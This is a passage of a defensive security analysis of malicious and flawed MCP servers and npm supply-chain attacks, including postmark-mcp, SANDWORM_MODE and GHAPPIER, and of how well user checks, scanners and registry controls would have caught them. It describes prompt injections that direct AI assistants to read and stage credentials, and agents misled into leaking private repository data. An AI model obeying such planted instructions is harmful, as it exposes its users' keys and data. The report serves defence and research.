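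The approval box is a weakness more specific to MCP. Before an email is sent, the box shows the user only what the model requested, not what the server will do. A user who carefully approves each message may feel safer than one who runs an ordinary program, but is no better protected against a malicious server.

These are good reasons to change how companies and client makers handle MCP servers, but they don't show that the protocol is broken. A different message format would not have exposed the blind copy. Josh Devon, a co-founder of the security company Flashpoint, told ReversingLabs that the case moved the threat from theory to a real attack. Unlike the earlier research demonstrations, it showed that at least one person had written a malicious MCP server and offered it to the public.

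Postmark has since published an official server on npm as `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`, a name that identifies its owner. Postmark said in 2026 that the server has 24 tools, pins its three dependencies to exact versions, and labels its requests so that emails sent through MCP can be identified in Postmark's logs. People who search npm for a Postmark server can now find a genuine one, which they could not in September 2025, but they still have to distinguish its name from that of any future copy.

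## What users could have checked, and which cases it would have caught

A user who searched Postmark's own documentation for postmark-mcp in September 2025 would not have found it, which was reason enough not to install it. The other three programs would have passed the same check because their publishers were genuine. Most checks look better in hindsight than they were, so it is fairer to judge them by what a user could have learned before the disclosure, without knowing what to look for.

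### Confirming the publisher

After the incident, Postmark told customers to avoid any package presented as Postmark's that does not appear in its official documentation. Postmark's GitHub project had instructions for installing the server from GitHub, so a user who started there had no reason to visit npm.

A person also has to make this check, because a model is easily misled by a name. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hostile server named as if it were PayPal's official one. In tests on ten combinations of AI application and model, a server with deceptive descriptions of this kind succeeded in 94 per cent of trials on average.

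A rule of installing only what a vendor's documentation lists would exclude most MCP servers, since volunteers write the great majority of them. It would still have allowed mcp-remote, which Cloudflare's documentation recommended, as well as GitHub's server and Anthropic's Inspector. The rule identifies the publisher correctly in all three cases, but users can't tell from the publisher whether the software has bugs or what a model will do with a stranger's text.

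### Popularity and reputation

The three non-malicious programs looked safest by popularity. GitHub's server had 14,000 stars when Invariant Labs published an attack on it, and developers downloaded the Inspector tens of thousands of times a week. The fake Postmark package looked busier than the genuine project and came from an established account, so a user who compared the two might well have preferred the fake.

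Kraishan (2026) tested whether stars predict safety across the official MCP registry in *Same Name, Different Server*. He ran a pattern-matching scanner over the code of 14,353 servers and found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of security findings (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When he sorted the servers into ten groups by popularity, 18.6 per cent of the second-least popular group had a serious finding, compared with 7.5 per cent of the most popular group. The groups in between followed no clear order.

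Kraishan concludes that stars are a poor guide to safety, which is right for choosing between two ordinary servers. But in his data, among servers of equal size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. Popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, which offsets much of this advantage.

Most servers have little reputation to consult. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Even so, at least 14 of the 20 participants in a study reported in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could make them more trusting. The researchers also submitted a test server whose README openly described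 its malicious purpose, and one listing site labelled it safe to use.

### Reading the code

The main file of postmark-mcp was a few hundred lines long, and the line that copied emails contained the word `Bcc` and a fixed address. A user with little programming knowledge could have spotted it by comparing version 1.0.15 with 1.0.16. But the user would have had to check every update, and to read the files that npm delivered, since the publisher could have kept a clean copy of the code elsewhere.

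Reading source code is less likely to reveal accidental flaws than malicious code. The Inspector lacked a password check, and missing code is harder to notice than suspicious code. The mcp-remote flaw depended on how three packages handled the same address, and JFrog's specialists needed several attempts to exploit it fully. An experienced reviewer could have found either flaw, but users of a testing tool or a relay were unlikely to commission a review. Reviewing the code of GitHub's server would not have helped, because it contained no bug to find.

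*Beyond the Protocol* gives some idea of how well users avoid malicious servers. The researchers built a mock website that offered 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen participants (75 per cent) chose at least one malicious server. They picked about three servers each on average, and someone who picked three at random would have chosen a malicious one 71 per cent of the time. The result suggests that participants did not consider safety at all, rather than that the malicious servers were especially tempting.

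The researchers then revealed that four of the servers were malicious and asked participants to identify them. Most people relied mainly on the source code. One participant found all four and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, compared with the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random, although they may have named fewer than four. The six people with a security background found 2.2 on average and the other 14 found 0.7, so expertise helped, but one of the six found none. Only one participant correctly explained the server built to turn malicious after an update, the design closest to postmark-mcp.

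The sample was small and recruited through universities, research institutes and personal referrals. Participants also had to examine a whole website in one sitting, which is harder than comparing two versions of one package. Still, relying on ordinary users to read code would be unwise.

### Pinning against patching

A user who pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 or earlier would never have run the line that copied emails. But a user who pinned the Inspector to 0.14.0, or mcp-remote to 0.1.15, would have kept a critical flaw after the fix was available. Pinning keeps out malicious updates but also security fixes, and users could not have known in advance whether pinning or updating would be safer in each case.

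Pinning had no effect on the GitHub attack, which did not depend on the server's version. Pinning a local copy to its May 2025 version would also have kept out the protections GitHub added later.

One compromise is to install new releases only after a delay. The publisher of postmark-mcp released the first malicious version on 17 September and Koi's report came out on 25 September, so a one-week delay would have been a day too short, but two weeks would have been enough. The same two-week delay would have postponed Anthropic's 13 June fix for the Inspector until 27 June, the day Oligo published its demonstration of the attack.

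The delay helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Users could make an exception for security fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as one. A company would probably do better to pin every server, subscribe to advisories about them, and have a named person approve each change. An individual with several servers is unlikely to keep that up.

Frequent changes make servers harder to check. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. About half had changed their description, packages or web address, and the median gap between changes for those servers was one day. The registry does not record tool definitions, so he could not detect changes in what the tools did.

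Users cannot pin a remote server to a version, because its operator decides what runs. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. He thinks most were routine migrations, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users of the change, and neither they nor the registry can distinguish a migration from a takeover. He suggests that clients remember the original host and ask the user before accepting a new one.

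### Auditing for known vulnerabilities

An audit compares the software on a machine with public lists of known flaws. It takes little effort, is rarely wrong about a listed version, and is the best way to find out that a pinned version has become dangerous. Once the advisories were public, an audit that covered the Inspector and mcp-remote would have flagged every old copy.

An audit would have found nothing until a problem was publicly listed. For the 79 days between Tenable's report on the Inspector and the fix, it would have passed a program that at least two companies knew to be unsafe. Security databases listed postmark-mcp nine days after its first malicious release. An audit by CVE number would have missed both this package and Invariant's attack on GitHub's server, and an audit of project dependencies would have missed any server started with an npx command.

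*VIPER-MCP* (2026) suggests how much the lists leave out. It describes a tool that traces a value from a tool call to a dangerous function in the server's code, then prompts an AI agent to make the call and checks whether harm results. Across 39,884 MCP server repositories, the tool confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, none of which an audit would have reported beforehand. Of these, 67 have since received CVE numbers.

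### How MCP scanners work

Several companies offer MCP scanners. The best known is mcp-scan, which Invariant created and Snyk now offers as its own open-source project. It reads the client's configuration to find the servers, starts or contacts each one, and requests its list of tools. It then searches the tool descriptions for text aimed at the model rather than the user, such as an instruction to read a key file first or to hide an action. It also looks for risky combinations of tools. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of MCP defences, mcp-scan can keep a record of trusted tools to detect later changes.

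Cisco's scanner checks descriptions against fixed text patterns and can also use a language model to assess them. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read the configuration and source code, so it may find malicious code that the descriptions don't mention. *MCP-38* (2026) sorts threats to MCP into 38 categories and lists each of five tools as covering between two and four. Some categories are more common or serious than others, so these low counts are only a rough measure of how well the tools protect users.

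A scan of tool descriptions would have passed postmark-mcp, because the descriptions didn't mention the blind copy. Comparing the tools against an earlier record would also have shown no change, if the `Bcc` line was the only notable difference. A scan would have missed the Inspector's flaw too, because it was in a background program that offers no tools to a model. With mcp-remote, the scanner would have read the tool descriptions of the remote server but not checked the relay itself. The scan might even have triggered the attack, because mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, and launching mcp-remote with a hostile address was enough.

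In the GitHub case, the tools were not malicious and their descriptions were accurate. The harmful text arrived later, in an issue. A scanner that checks combinations of tools could still have warned that one server gave access to private data and public text, along with a way to publish. Invariant says its automated analyser discovered the problem this way. Such a warning is useful before connecting the server, but it would apply to nearly everyone who uses the server as intended.

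### What independent tests found

Three research groups have published tests that make the scanners' results comparable to some degree.

| Test | Scanner | Harmful or flawed cases flagged | Other cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | mcp-scan | 4 of 120 (3%) | Not measured |
| *VIPER-MCP* | Cisco's scanner with a language model | 35 of 130 (27%) | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| *VIPER-MCP* | MCPSafetyScanner, a research tool | 47 of 130 (36%) | 56 of 130 (43%) |
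| King and colleagues | Cisco's scanner, fixed patterns only | 116 of 731 (16%) | 16% of 1,140 |

Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did much better and recognised seven of the ten servers with malicious code inside a tool, the group that most resembles postmark-mcp. But each scan cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes, and the results were unstable. The researchers assembled the servers from a small stock of parts, including only ten malicious tools, so there were far fewer than 120 independent tests. They also did not scan harmless servers, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

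The *VIPER-MCP* test did include harmless servers. Cisco's scanner flagged nearly the same share of flawed and harmless servers, so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. MCPSafetyScanner flagged harmless servers more often than flawed ones. The test was hard for Cisco's scanner because the flaws were in code and the scanner mostly judges descriptions. The researchers' own tool missed only ten of the 130 flawed servers and raised no false alarms, but it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of them. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed about 16 per cent of those, which is still far better than its rivals.

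King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, altered real MCP servers to behave maliciously and recorded an AI agent using them. Cisco's scanner, with its language model switched off, caught 15.9 per cent of the sessions in which an attack took effect and flagged 16.3 per cent of the others. Some of the others used a tampered server whose attack had not taken effect, so some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings. The scanner's patterns looked for set phrases, and the researchers had worded the same demands differently.

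More patterns would not fix the main problem, because 52 of the 82 tampered variants left the tool list unchanged, and a scanner that reads only the list cannot detect them. Most of these researchers work for Amazon Web Services, and they were comparing Cisco's product with their own detectors, which record what the server does while it runs. The quality of those detectors does not affect the count of 52, though the researchers' choice of which attacks to write does.

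Scanners that examine code have more evidence to check. *MalTool* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid malicious code in real MCP tools. In 441 of them, the code sent the tool's inputs to an outside machine, much as postmark-mcp exposed the emails it was given. Cisco's scanner missed 13.6 per cent of these and AI-Infra-Guard missed 46.9 per cent. VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus programs, missed every one in a sample of 100.

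Those figures may overstate how well the scanners work. Semgrep's code scanner missed all 100 examples of this behaviour when the malicious code stood alone, but flagged 37 per cent of real tools with similar code hidden in them, probably because of something in the legitimate code. The hidden code in this test also contacted an attacker's machine directly. The blind copy was sent through Postmark, so a scanner that looks for unusual connections might have missed it.

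### How common flawed and malicious servers are

Kraishan's census is the most careful of the large surveys because he measured the scanner's mistakes. He collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and was able to fetch and scan code for two-thirds of them. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1 per cent. He checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56 per cent correct. After he corrected for errors in each type of finding separately, the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness fell to about 7.6 per cent.

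Most of that figure comes from servers that accept connections without checking who is calling, which is roughly the flaw the Inspector had. The corrected estimate for this weakness is 6.8 per cent. The estimate for command injection, the type closest to the mcp-remote flaw, fell from 1.06 to 0.18 per cent because only seven of the 42 findings Kraishan checked were real. He did all the checking himself, and no second reviewer has tested his judgement. A finding also means only that the code matches a risky pattern, and an attacker may not be able to exploit it.

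Kraishan's scanner found no tool descriptions with openly planted instructions. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, as summarised in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), reported tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers. At that rate, Kraishan should have found almost 800 cases. The two studies scanned different servers with different tools, and he argues that published rates are not comparable unless researchers measure how often their scanners are wrong. These differences seem the most likely explanation for much of the gap, though his scanner's patterns would also have missed cleverly disguised instructions.

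The range of published figures supports his point. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers in mid-2025 for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), and Kraishan cites their count of 833 vulnerable ones, or 1.2 per cent. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers over the internet. That method can't reach local servers, which the researchers say may be the majority.

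None of this shows how many servers resemble postmark-mcp. Kraishan's scanner looks for eight kinds of weakness, and code that adds a hidden recipient to an email isn't one of them. He found no planted instructions, but the servers he scanned could still be malicious in other ways.

### The finders' commercial interest

Koi, JFrog, Oligo, Tenable, Invariant and Snyk all sell security products, so each stood to gain from an alarming report. Their technical evidence mostly doesn't depend on trusting them. Snyk published the code of postmark-mcp, Tenable gave a demonstration that others could repeat, and the makers of the Inspector and mcp-remote confirmed the flaws in those tools by fixing them. Invariant published a full record of its agent's actions.

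Their recommendations need more care. In its advisory, Tenable tells users to upgrade the Inspector, which is free and removes the flaw. Invariant's advice to limit which repositories the agent can reach is also sound, but Invariant promotes two of its own products in the same post. Snyk recommends mcp-scan in its report on postmark-mcp, but concedes that the attack was a backdoor in the code, not the kind of manipulation mcp-scan detects. A reader who followed that advice and got a clean result could have felt safe with the package still installed.

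### Approving each tool call

User approval is the only check here that works during an attack and needs no preparation. It could have stopped the GitHub leak, but in the other three attacks, the user would have seen nothing suspicious to refuse.

*Beyond the Protocol* gives figures for Invariant's claim that many users stop reading the boxes. Nine of the 20 participants interviewed admitted that they no longer examined warnings and permission requests closely after their first few uses. Five habitually let the application approve everything automatically. Even the one participant who had identified all four malicious servers said that he checked the first couple of times and then would "just approve everything by default".

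*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) identifies three main ways developers keep a person involved: requiring approval before a tool runs, logging calls, and allowing certain tools in advance. A log would have helped the GitHub user understand the leak, but only after the pull request was public. For postmark-mcp, the client's log would have recorded the same innocent-looking call that the user had approved.

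### Limiting credentials and using a sandbox

A token limited to a single repository remains the most dependable defence against the GitHub attack. Limiting what each key could access would not have stopped attackers from running commands in the Inspector and mcp-remote cases, but it would have left them less to steal. It would have helped little against postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and misused that permission.

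A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack. If a developer had run the Inspector in a container, which gives a program its own separate file system, a malicious web page might still have reached the proxy, but its commands would have run inside the container, away from the developer's documents. The same applies to mcp-remote. Containers usually run Linux, so JFrog's PowerShell attack would probably have failed there. However, mcp-remote has to open the user's browser for the login, which a program in a container normally can't do without extra setup.

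The user also has to check what the container can reach. Zhao and colleagues wrote a configuration that started a server in a container but gave it the computer's whole disk, with administrator-level access. All three AI applications they tested accepted it. A user who knew only that containers are safer would have seen this configuration as a precaution.

The table shows whether each check would have prevented the harm if the user had done it properly.

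| Check | GitHub's server | MCP Inspector | mcp-remote | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the publisher | No, GitHub made it | No, Anthropic made it | No, the publisher was genuine | Yes |
| Popularity and reputation | No | No | No | No, the fake looked busier than the original |
| Reading the code or its changes | No, there was no bug | Only with expert review | Only with expert review of three packages | Yes, if the user read version 1.0.16 before running it |
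| Pinning an early version | No | No, it keeps the flaw | No, it keeps the flaw | Yes, at 1.0.15 or earlier |
| Auditing for known flaws | No | Only after disclosure | Only after disclosure | Only after disclosure, and only with a list that includes malware |
| Scanning tool descriptions | Perhaps, as a warning about the combination of tools | No | No, and the scan might start the attack | No |
| Approving each tool call | Yes, if the user reads the text | No | No | No |
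| Limiting credentials | Yes, with a token for one repository | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | No |
| Running it in a sandbox | No | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | No |

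## What npm and the MCP registries check, and the attacks that tested them

Neither npm nor the official MCP Registry requires anyone to read a server's code before publication. npm mainly checks that the uploader has the right to publish the package, and it removes malware after detection. The MCP Registry checks who controls the name a server is listed under. Four cases between November 2025 and September 2026 showed where these checks fail.

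### How npm decides who may publish

For years, npm let publishers use classic tokens in place of a login. These tokens had broad access and could stay valid indefinitely, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026). Anyone who stole one could release new versions of its owner's packages.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud (a program that copies itself from one package to the next) spread through maintainers' compromised accounts. GitHub learned of it on 14 September, the day before the first version of postmark-mcp appeared. It removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Later that month, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed to leave publishers only three routes:

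1. A person publishes from their own computer and confirms it with two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity on top of the password.
2. A program publishes with a granular token, which has narrower permissions than a classic one and expires after seven days.
3. An automated build publishes through trusted publishing, which needs no stored token.

GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) ended the creation of classic tokens in November, and GitHub revoked the existing ones on 9 December. But GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) let publishing tokens last 90 days instead of seven and let their owners set them to skip 2FA. The Hacker News called such tokens extremely similar to the old ones and noted that a fake email can still trick a maintainer into giving away both a password and a one-time code.

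GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026 that npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (2FA) would lose permissions in two steps. The first step is complete. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), these tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's publishing settings. They can still publish packages directly, but GitHub aims to end that in January 2027.

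After that, such a token will only be able to stage a release, which means uploading it for a maintainer to approve with 2FA. Staging has been an option since May 2026. In September, GitHub added a token that can stage but not publish (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). This token can still move labels such as "latest", which determines the version npm delivers by default, so a thief could presumably use it to send new users an old version with a known flaw.

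GitHub has also made stolen accounts harder to use. Since June 2026, it has made high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after the email address changes or someone uses a 2FA recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react.

### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

Trusted publishing, available on npm since July 2025, replaces the stored token with a check on where a release was built:

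1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs on its own machines, for example to build a release.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. npm compares that token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The release receives a provenance attestation, a signed public record of the repository, the workflow and the commit (a saved set of changes to the code) that produced it.

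Datadog Security Labs considers the lack of a long-lived token the obvious advantage, since there is no stored secret to leak. Attestations address the risk that a publisher shows clean code on GitHub but uploads something else to npm. They let a reader find the exact code behind a release. The main obstacle to attestations had been that each project needed to manage its own cryptographic keys, but a project called Sigstore had removed that need by the time Hutchings (2022) proposed them for npm.

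Trusted publishing also had a flaw, described in Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). npm recorded the approved repository only by name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish a release of the package with a valid attestation. Researchers at Bloom Security tested this on their own package and counted more than 1,500 other exposed packages. They said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

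GitHub confirmed the report on 9 June 2026 and announced a change on 2 October. A package's first successful release now ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity, and unused settings expire after 48 hours. GitHub did not say whether it had made the same change to settings already in use, so maintainers who have renamed a repository may want to check theirs.

### Malware scanning, install scripts and delays

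GitHub scans more than 30,000 npm packages a day for malware, and people confirm the findings, according to automated-website.pages.dev's summary of a GitHub post. In July 2026, GitHub announced malware scanning at publication.

That month, The Hacker News (2026) reported that npm 12 turns off install scripts by default. These scripts run while npm installs a package, before the user has started it, and worms use them to steal keys quickly. Users can still approve the scripts they need. The change protects users less from malicious MCP servers than from malicious ordinary libraries, because the client starts the server soon after installation and malicious code can run then.

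Two other protections delay new releases. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes, which it proposes immediately. In October, GitHub added a package firewall that checks npm packages before they reach a developer's machine. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) reports that it blocks known malware, critical vulnerabilities and brand-new versions, and that a company can set its own waiting period. Because npx downloads packages using npm's settings, the firewall should also cover MCP servers started with an npx command. Checks of project dependencies miss these servers.

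But few people have the firewall. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub crea un firewall per bloccare i pacchetti malware prima dell'installazione* describes it as a public preview for GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers, so someone who adds a server to Claude Desktop at home does not have it.

### What the official MCP Registry verifies

The MCP project opened its registry as a preview on 8 September 2025, and the registry's documentation still calls it a preview. Each entry gives a server's name, its description and the place to get it, such as an npm package or a web address, but the registry holds no code.

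Publishers must prove that they control the name they list a server under. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can use only names that begin with `io.github.alice/`, according to the Model Context Protocol project's authentication guide. The owner of example.com can use names that begin with `com.example/` after proving control of the domain. If the registry entry points to an npm package, the package must also contain an `mcpName` field that matches the entry's name, which keeps publishers from listing somebody else's package as their own.

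The registry does not examine the code. Its documentation leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The moderation policy tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The MCP maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities, so an entry for a server with a flaw like the Inspector's could stay up indefinitely.

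When the maintainers remove an entry, they mark it "deleted", but its details usually remain available, and each marketplace decides whether to stop listing it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, marketplaces are expected to fetch new data perhaps once an hour.

The name check helps only people who look at the prefix. A server called `io.github.alice/postmark` could be correctly registered even if it had nothing to do with Postmark. The security company SafeDep found in *The State of MCP Registries* that imitation names remained a problem despite the checks.

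### Whether these checks would have stopped postmark-mcp

The table applies each check to postmark-mcp, including those that GitHub introduced afterwards.

| Check | Likely effect on postmark-mcp |
|---|---|
| 2FA and shorter-lived tokens | None, unless someone had stolen the publisher's account |
| Staged publishing | None, because the publisher could approve their own release |
| Trusted publishing and attestations | None by themselves, though an attestation would have named a repository that wasn't Postmark's |
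| Blocking install scripts | None, because the copying happened when the server sent an email |
| Scanning at publication | Uncertain, because adding a recipient is normal in email software |
| A three-day delay | Too short, because eight days passed between the first malicious release and Koi's report |
| The MCP Registry's name check | It would have reserved names based on Postmark's domain, but the publisher could have used a GitHub name or ignored the registry |
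| Removal from npm | It stopped new downloads, but only after the copying had begun |

Most of npm's reforms are meant to stop outsiders from taking control of an honest publisher's package. The postmark-mcp publisher seems to have uploaded their own package from their own account, so these reforms would not have blocked the upload.

The strongest protection would have been an MCP client that accepted only servers listed in the registry under the vendor's own domain. No client could have relied on that, because the registry was a week old when postmark-mcp appeared and few vendors had likely registered by then.

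### Postman's own server, November 2025

Postman makes software for testing web services and is not connected with Postmark. In November 2025, malicious versions of Postman's official MCP server appeared on npm under Postman's own name. A second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm had published them. Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, Postman's account of the incident, gives the sequence in Pacific time:

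1. At 16:03 on 23 November, the worm infected packages from AsyncAPI, another project, which some of Postman's services use.
2. At 21:00, an automated build at Postman installed the infected packages. The project lacked a proper lockfile, which would have fixed each dependency to an exact version.
3. The worm found an npm token in the build that could publish many of Postman's packages. For 17 of them, Postman had not switched on the setting that requires 2FA and refuses tokens.
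4. Over the next fifteen minutes, the worm published three infected versions of each of the 17.

*Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` among them. A user who checked the publisher, as advised, would have found the right company and package but could still have installed the worm. It stole tokens and other credentials and posted them on GitHub, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), and could destroy the user's home directory.

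Postman's staff began investigating just after midnight and deleted the infected versions of 13 packages at 02:11. npm would not let them delete the infected versions of the other four because other public packages depended on them. That rule is meant to stop publishers from breaking other people's software, but here it kept malware available until npm's support staff removed it at 07:56. Postman has not said whether the MCP server was among those four packages.

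Postman wrote that the infected packages were available for about six hours, but its timeline shows almost eleven. The shorter figure probably comes from an early statement that the last removal was at 03:30, a time Postman later corrected. OSV published its record of the infected MCP server about 35 minutes after the last removal, so an audit against OSV could find copies already on a machine but could not have warned anyone while npm still offered them.

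A setting to refuse tokens was already available and would have stopped the worm. GitHub had said in September that it would make this setting the default, but had not done so before the worm reached these 17 packages. Postman has since applied the setting to all its packages and moved to trusted publishing. Publishers who still allow tokens that skip 2FA are open to the same attack until GitHub's January 2027 change.

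Confirming the publisher is still worthwhile because it would have exposed postmark-mcp, but it does not show whether someone else controls the package owner's tokens at the time. Pinning an older version, or waiting a day before installing a new one, would have protected Postman's users. Postman said the attack did not affect customer data but did not say how many people had installed the infected versions.

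### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026

In February 2026, the security company Socket found a worm it named SANDWORM_MODE in at least 19 npm packages. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, the packages imitated popular tools, including Claude Code, and still behaved like the libraries they copied. Many had names that differed from the real ones by a letter or two.

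Once installed, the malware searched for the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue (an AI assistant for VS Code) and added its own MCP server to them. Clients automatically start the servers in their configuration, so a developer who never looked for an MCP server could end up running one without choosing or approving it.

This attack bypassed the MCP Registry and every marketplace that copies it, because the malicious server never had to be listed in any of them. Even perfect registry reviews would not have stopped it. npm, which hosted the packages that carried the malware, was the only platform in a position to stop the attack.

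The planted server offered three harmless-looking tools. The Hacker News reports that each contained a prompt injection telling the AI assistant to read files with login keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens, then copy them to a local folder for the malware to collect later. The security company Endor Labs also described the server in its own analysis (Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*). These reports don't name a victim or say whether an assistant followed the instructions.

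The malware already had the user's permissions and was stealing credentials directly, so planting a server seems roundabout. One likely advantage is that the server could remain after a developer found and deleted the package, because the developer might leave the new line in the client's configuration. Security software may also be less likely to flag a familiar AI application for reading a file than an unknown program.

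After Socket reported the attack, npm deleted the packages, GitHub removed related accounts and repositories, and Cloudflare shut down services the attackers used to receive stolen data. Developers still had to check their own configuration files for servers they didn't recognise. A client could make this easier by asking for confirmation before it starts a server added since the last launch, although malware with the user's permissions might be able to falsify the client's records.

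The attackers also tried to evade inspection by making the malware wait 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine before it added the server. Someone who ran a suspicious package for a day would have missed that stage but could have noticed the first thefts, which began within seconds. Socket also found four packages with no malicious code, which the attackers may have been saving for later.

### The unclaimed name mcp-server-postgres, June 2026

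The MCP project's server for the PostgreSQL database had a scoped npm name that identified its owner. In June 2026, someone published a package under the shorter, unclaimed name `mcp-server-postgres`. A user who typed that name from memory after `npx` would have downloaded and run a stranger's code.

The publisher called the package a "canary" for research into npx confusion, in which people run an npx command with a plausible but wrong package name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) repeats this description but does not identify the publisher or confirm the research. The code is consistent with the claim. On installation, a script sent the computer's name, current folder, operating system, and npm and Node versions to an outside address, which is enough to count the people who make the mistake. The record doesn't mention any theft of passwords or keys.

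Amazon's scanner still classed the package as malicious because it used a misleading name and sent out information without consent. That classification seems right, since a computer's name and folder path can reveal a person's or a company's name, and users could not know that the publisher would collect nothing else. The MCP Registry's policy likewise provides for removing malware "regardless of intentions".

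In OSV's record, GitHub also warns that any computer with the package should be considered "fully compromised" and that every key on it should be replaced. This appears to be GitHub's standard text for malware. It overstates the danger of the script that Amazon described, though it is sensible advice for a package nobody has examined.

Amazon flagged the package's first version on 9 June and a second on 12 June, but OSV did not import GitHub's advisory until 20 August, 72 days after Amazon's first report. A tool that relied only on GitHub's advisories would have missed the package for most of the summer.

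npm lets the first comer take almost any free name, and nine months after postmark-mcp the same opening was still there for a much better-known server. The MCP Registry's name check doesn't apply to someone who types an npm name directly. npm 12 should have blocked this particular install script by default, but a more determined publisher could put the same code in the server itself, which npx starts as soon as the download finishes.

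Owners can protect themselves by publishing a harmless package under each obvious name, though they have to guess the names first. npm could also refuse new names that closely resemble well-known packages.

### GHAPPIER, September 2026

For 105 minutes on 9 September 2026, an attacker used the account of a maintainer of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a legitimate MCP server. The resulting malicious release had valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine reports the findings of the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER.

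The attacker already had write access to the project's main code. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got it, but suspects that malware on a developer's computer stole it. The attacker altered three lines so that any change to the main code would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The next, 0.2.21, worked, and npm offered it as the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

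The harmful code was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. It started a chain of downloads that ended with a program that let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The code ran when the server started, not during installation, so npm 12's block on install scripts would not have stopped it. Installing the release without starting it was safe, but MCP users who launch the server with npx do both in one step.

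The attestation accurately proved that GitHub's machines had built the release from a particular commit in the project's real repository, using the project's own workflow. The public record even listed the attacker's commit. But the attestation did not prove that the maintainer had written or approved the commit, that anyone had read it, or that the code was safe. CloudSEK likewise noted that provenance does not attest to whether the source was honest.

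Trusted publishing also let anyone who could change the repository's code and workflow publish to npm, because npm accepted whatever the approved workflow produced. The attacker therefore did not need an npm password or token.

By September this was a familiar problem, after attackers had obtained valid attestations for malicious releases in at least three larger incidents:

- In May, attackers planted code in the build system of TanStack, a group of web development libraries. It took an identity token from the memory of a running release workflow and published 84 malicious versions. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher who called it the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages.
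- On 1 June, an attacker with a stolen maintainer account published more than 30 Red Hat packages from short-lived side branches of the code. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that the protection on the main branch was intact throughout.
- On 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to a commentary, SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

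SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard for these build records, concluded that valid provenance had not protected TanStack's users. A stricter rule that accepted releases only from the main branch could have blocked Red Hat's compromised releases, because the attacker used side branches. The same rule would have accepted the releases of keyv and dforge-mcp, which came from the main branch.

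Attestations are still useful. An attacker who uploads a release from their own computer with a stolen token can't easily produce one that names the real repository, so a missing attestation is a warning if earlier releases had them. Attestations also help investigators find the commit that introduced the malware. But a green tick next to a release on npm doesn't show that the code is safe, though users could easily think it does.

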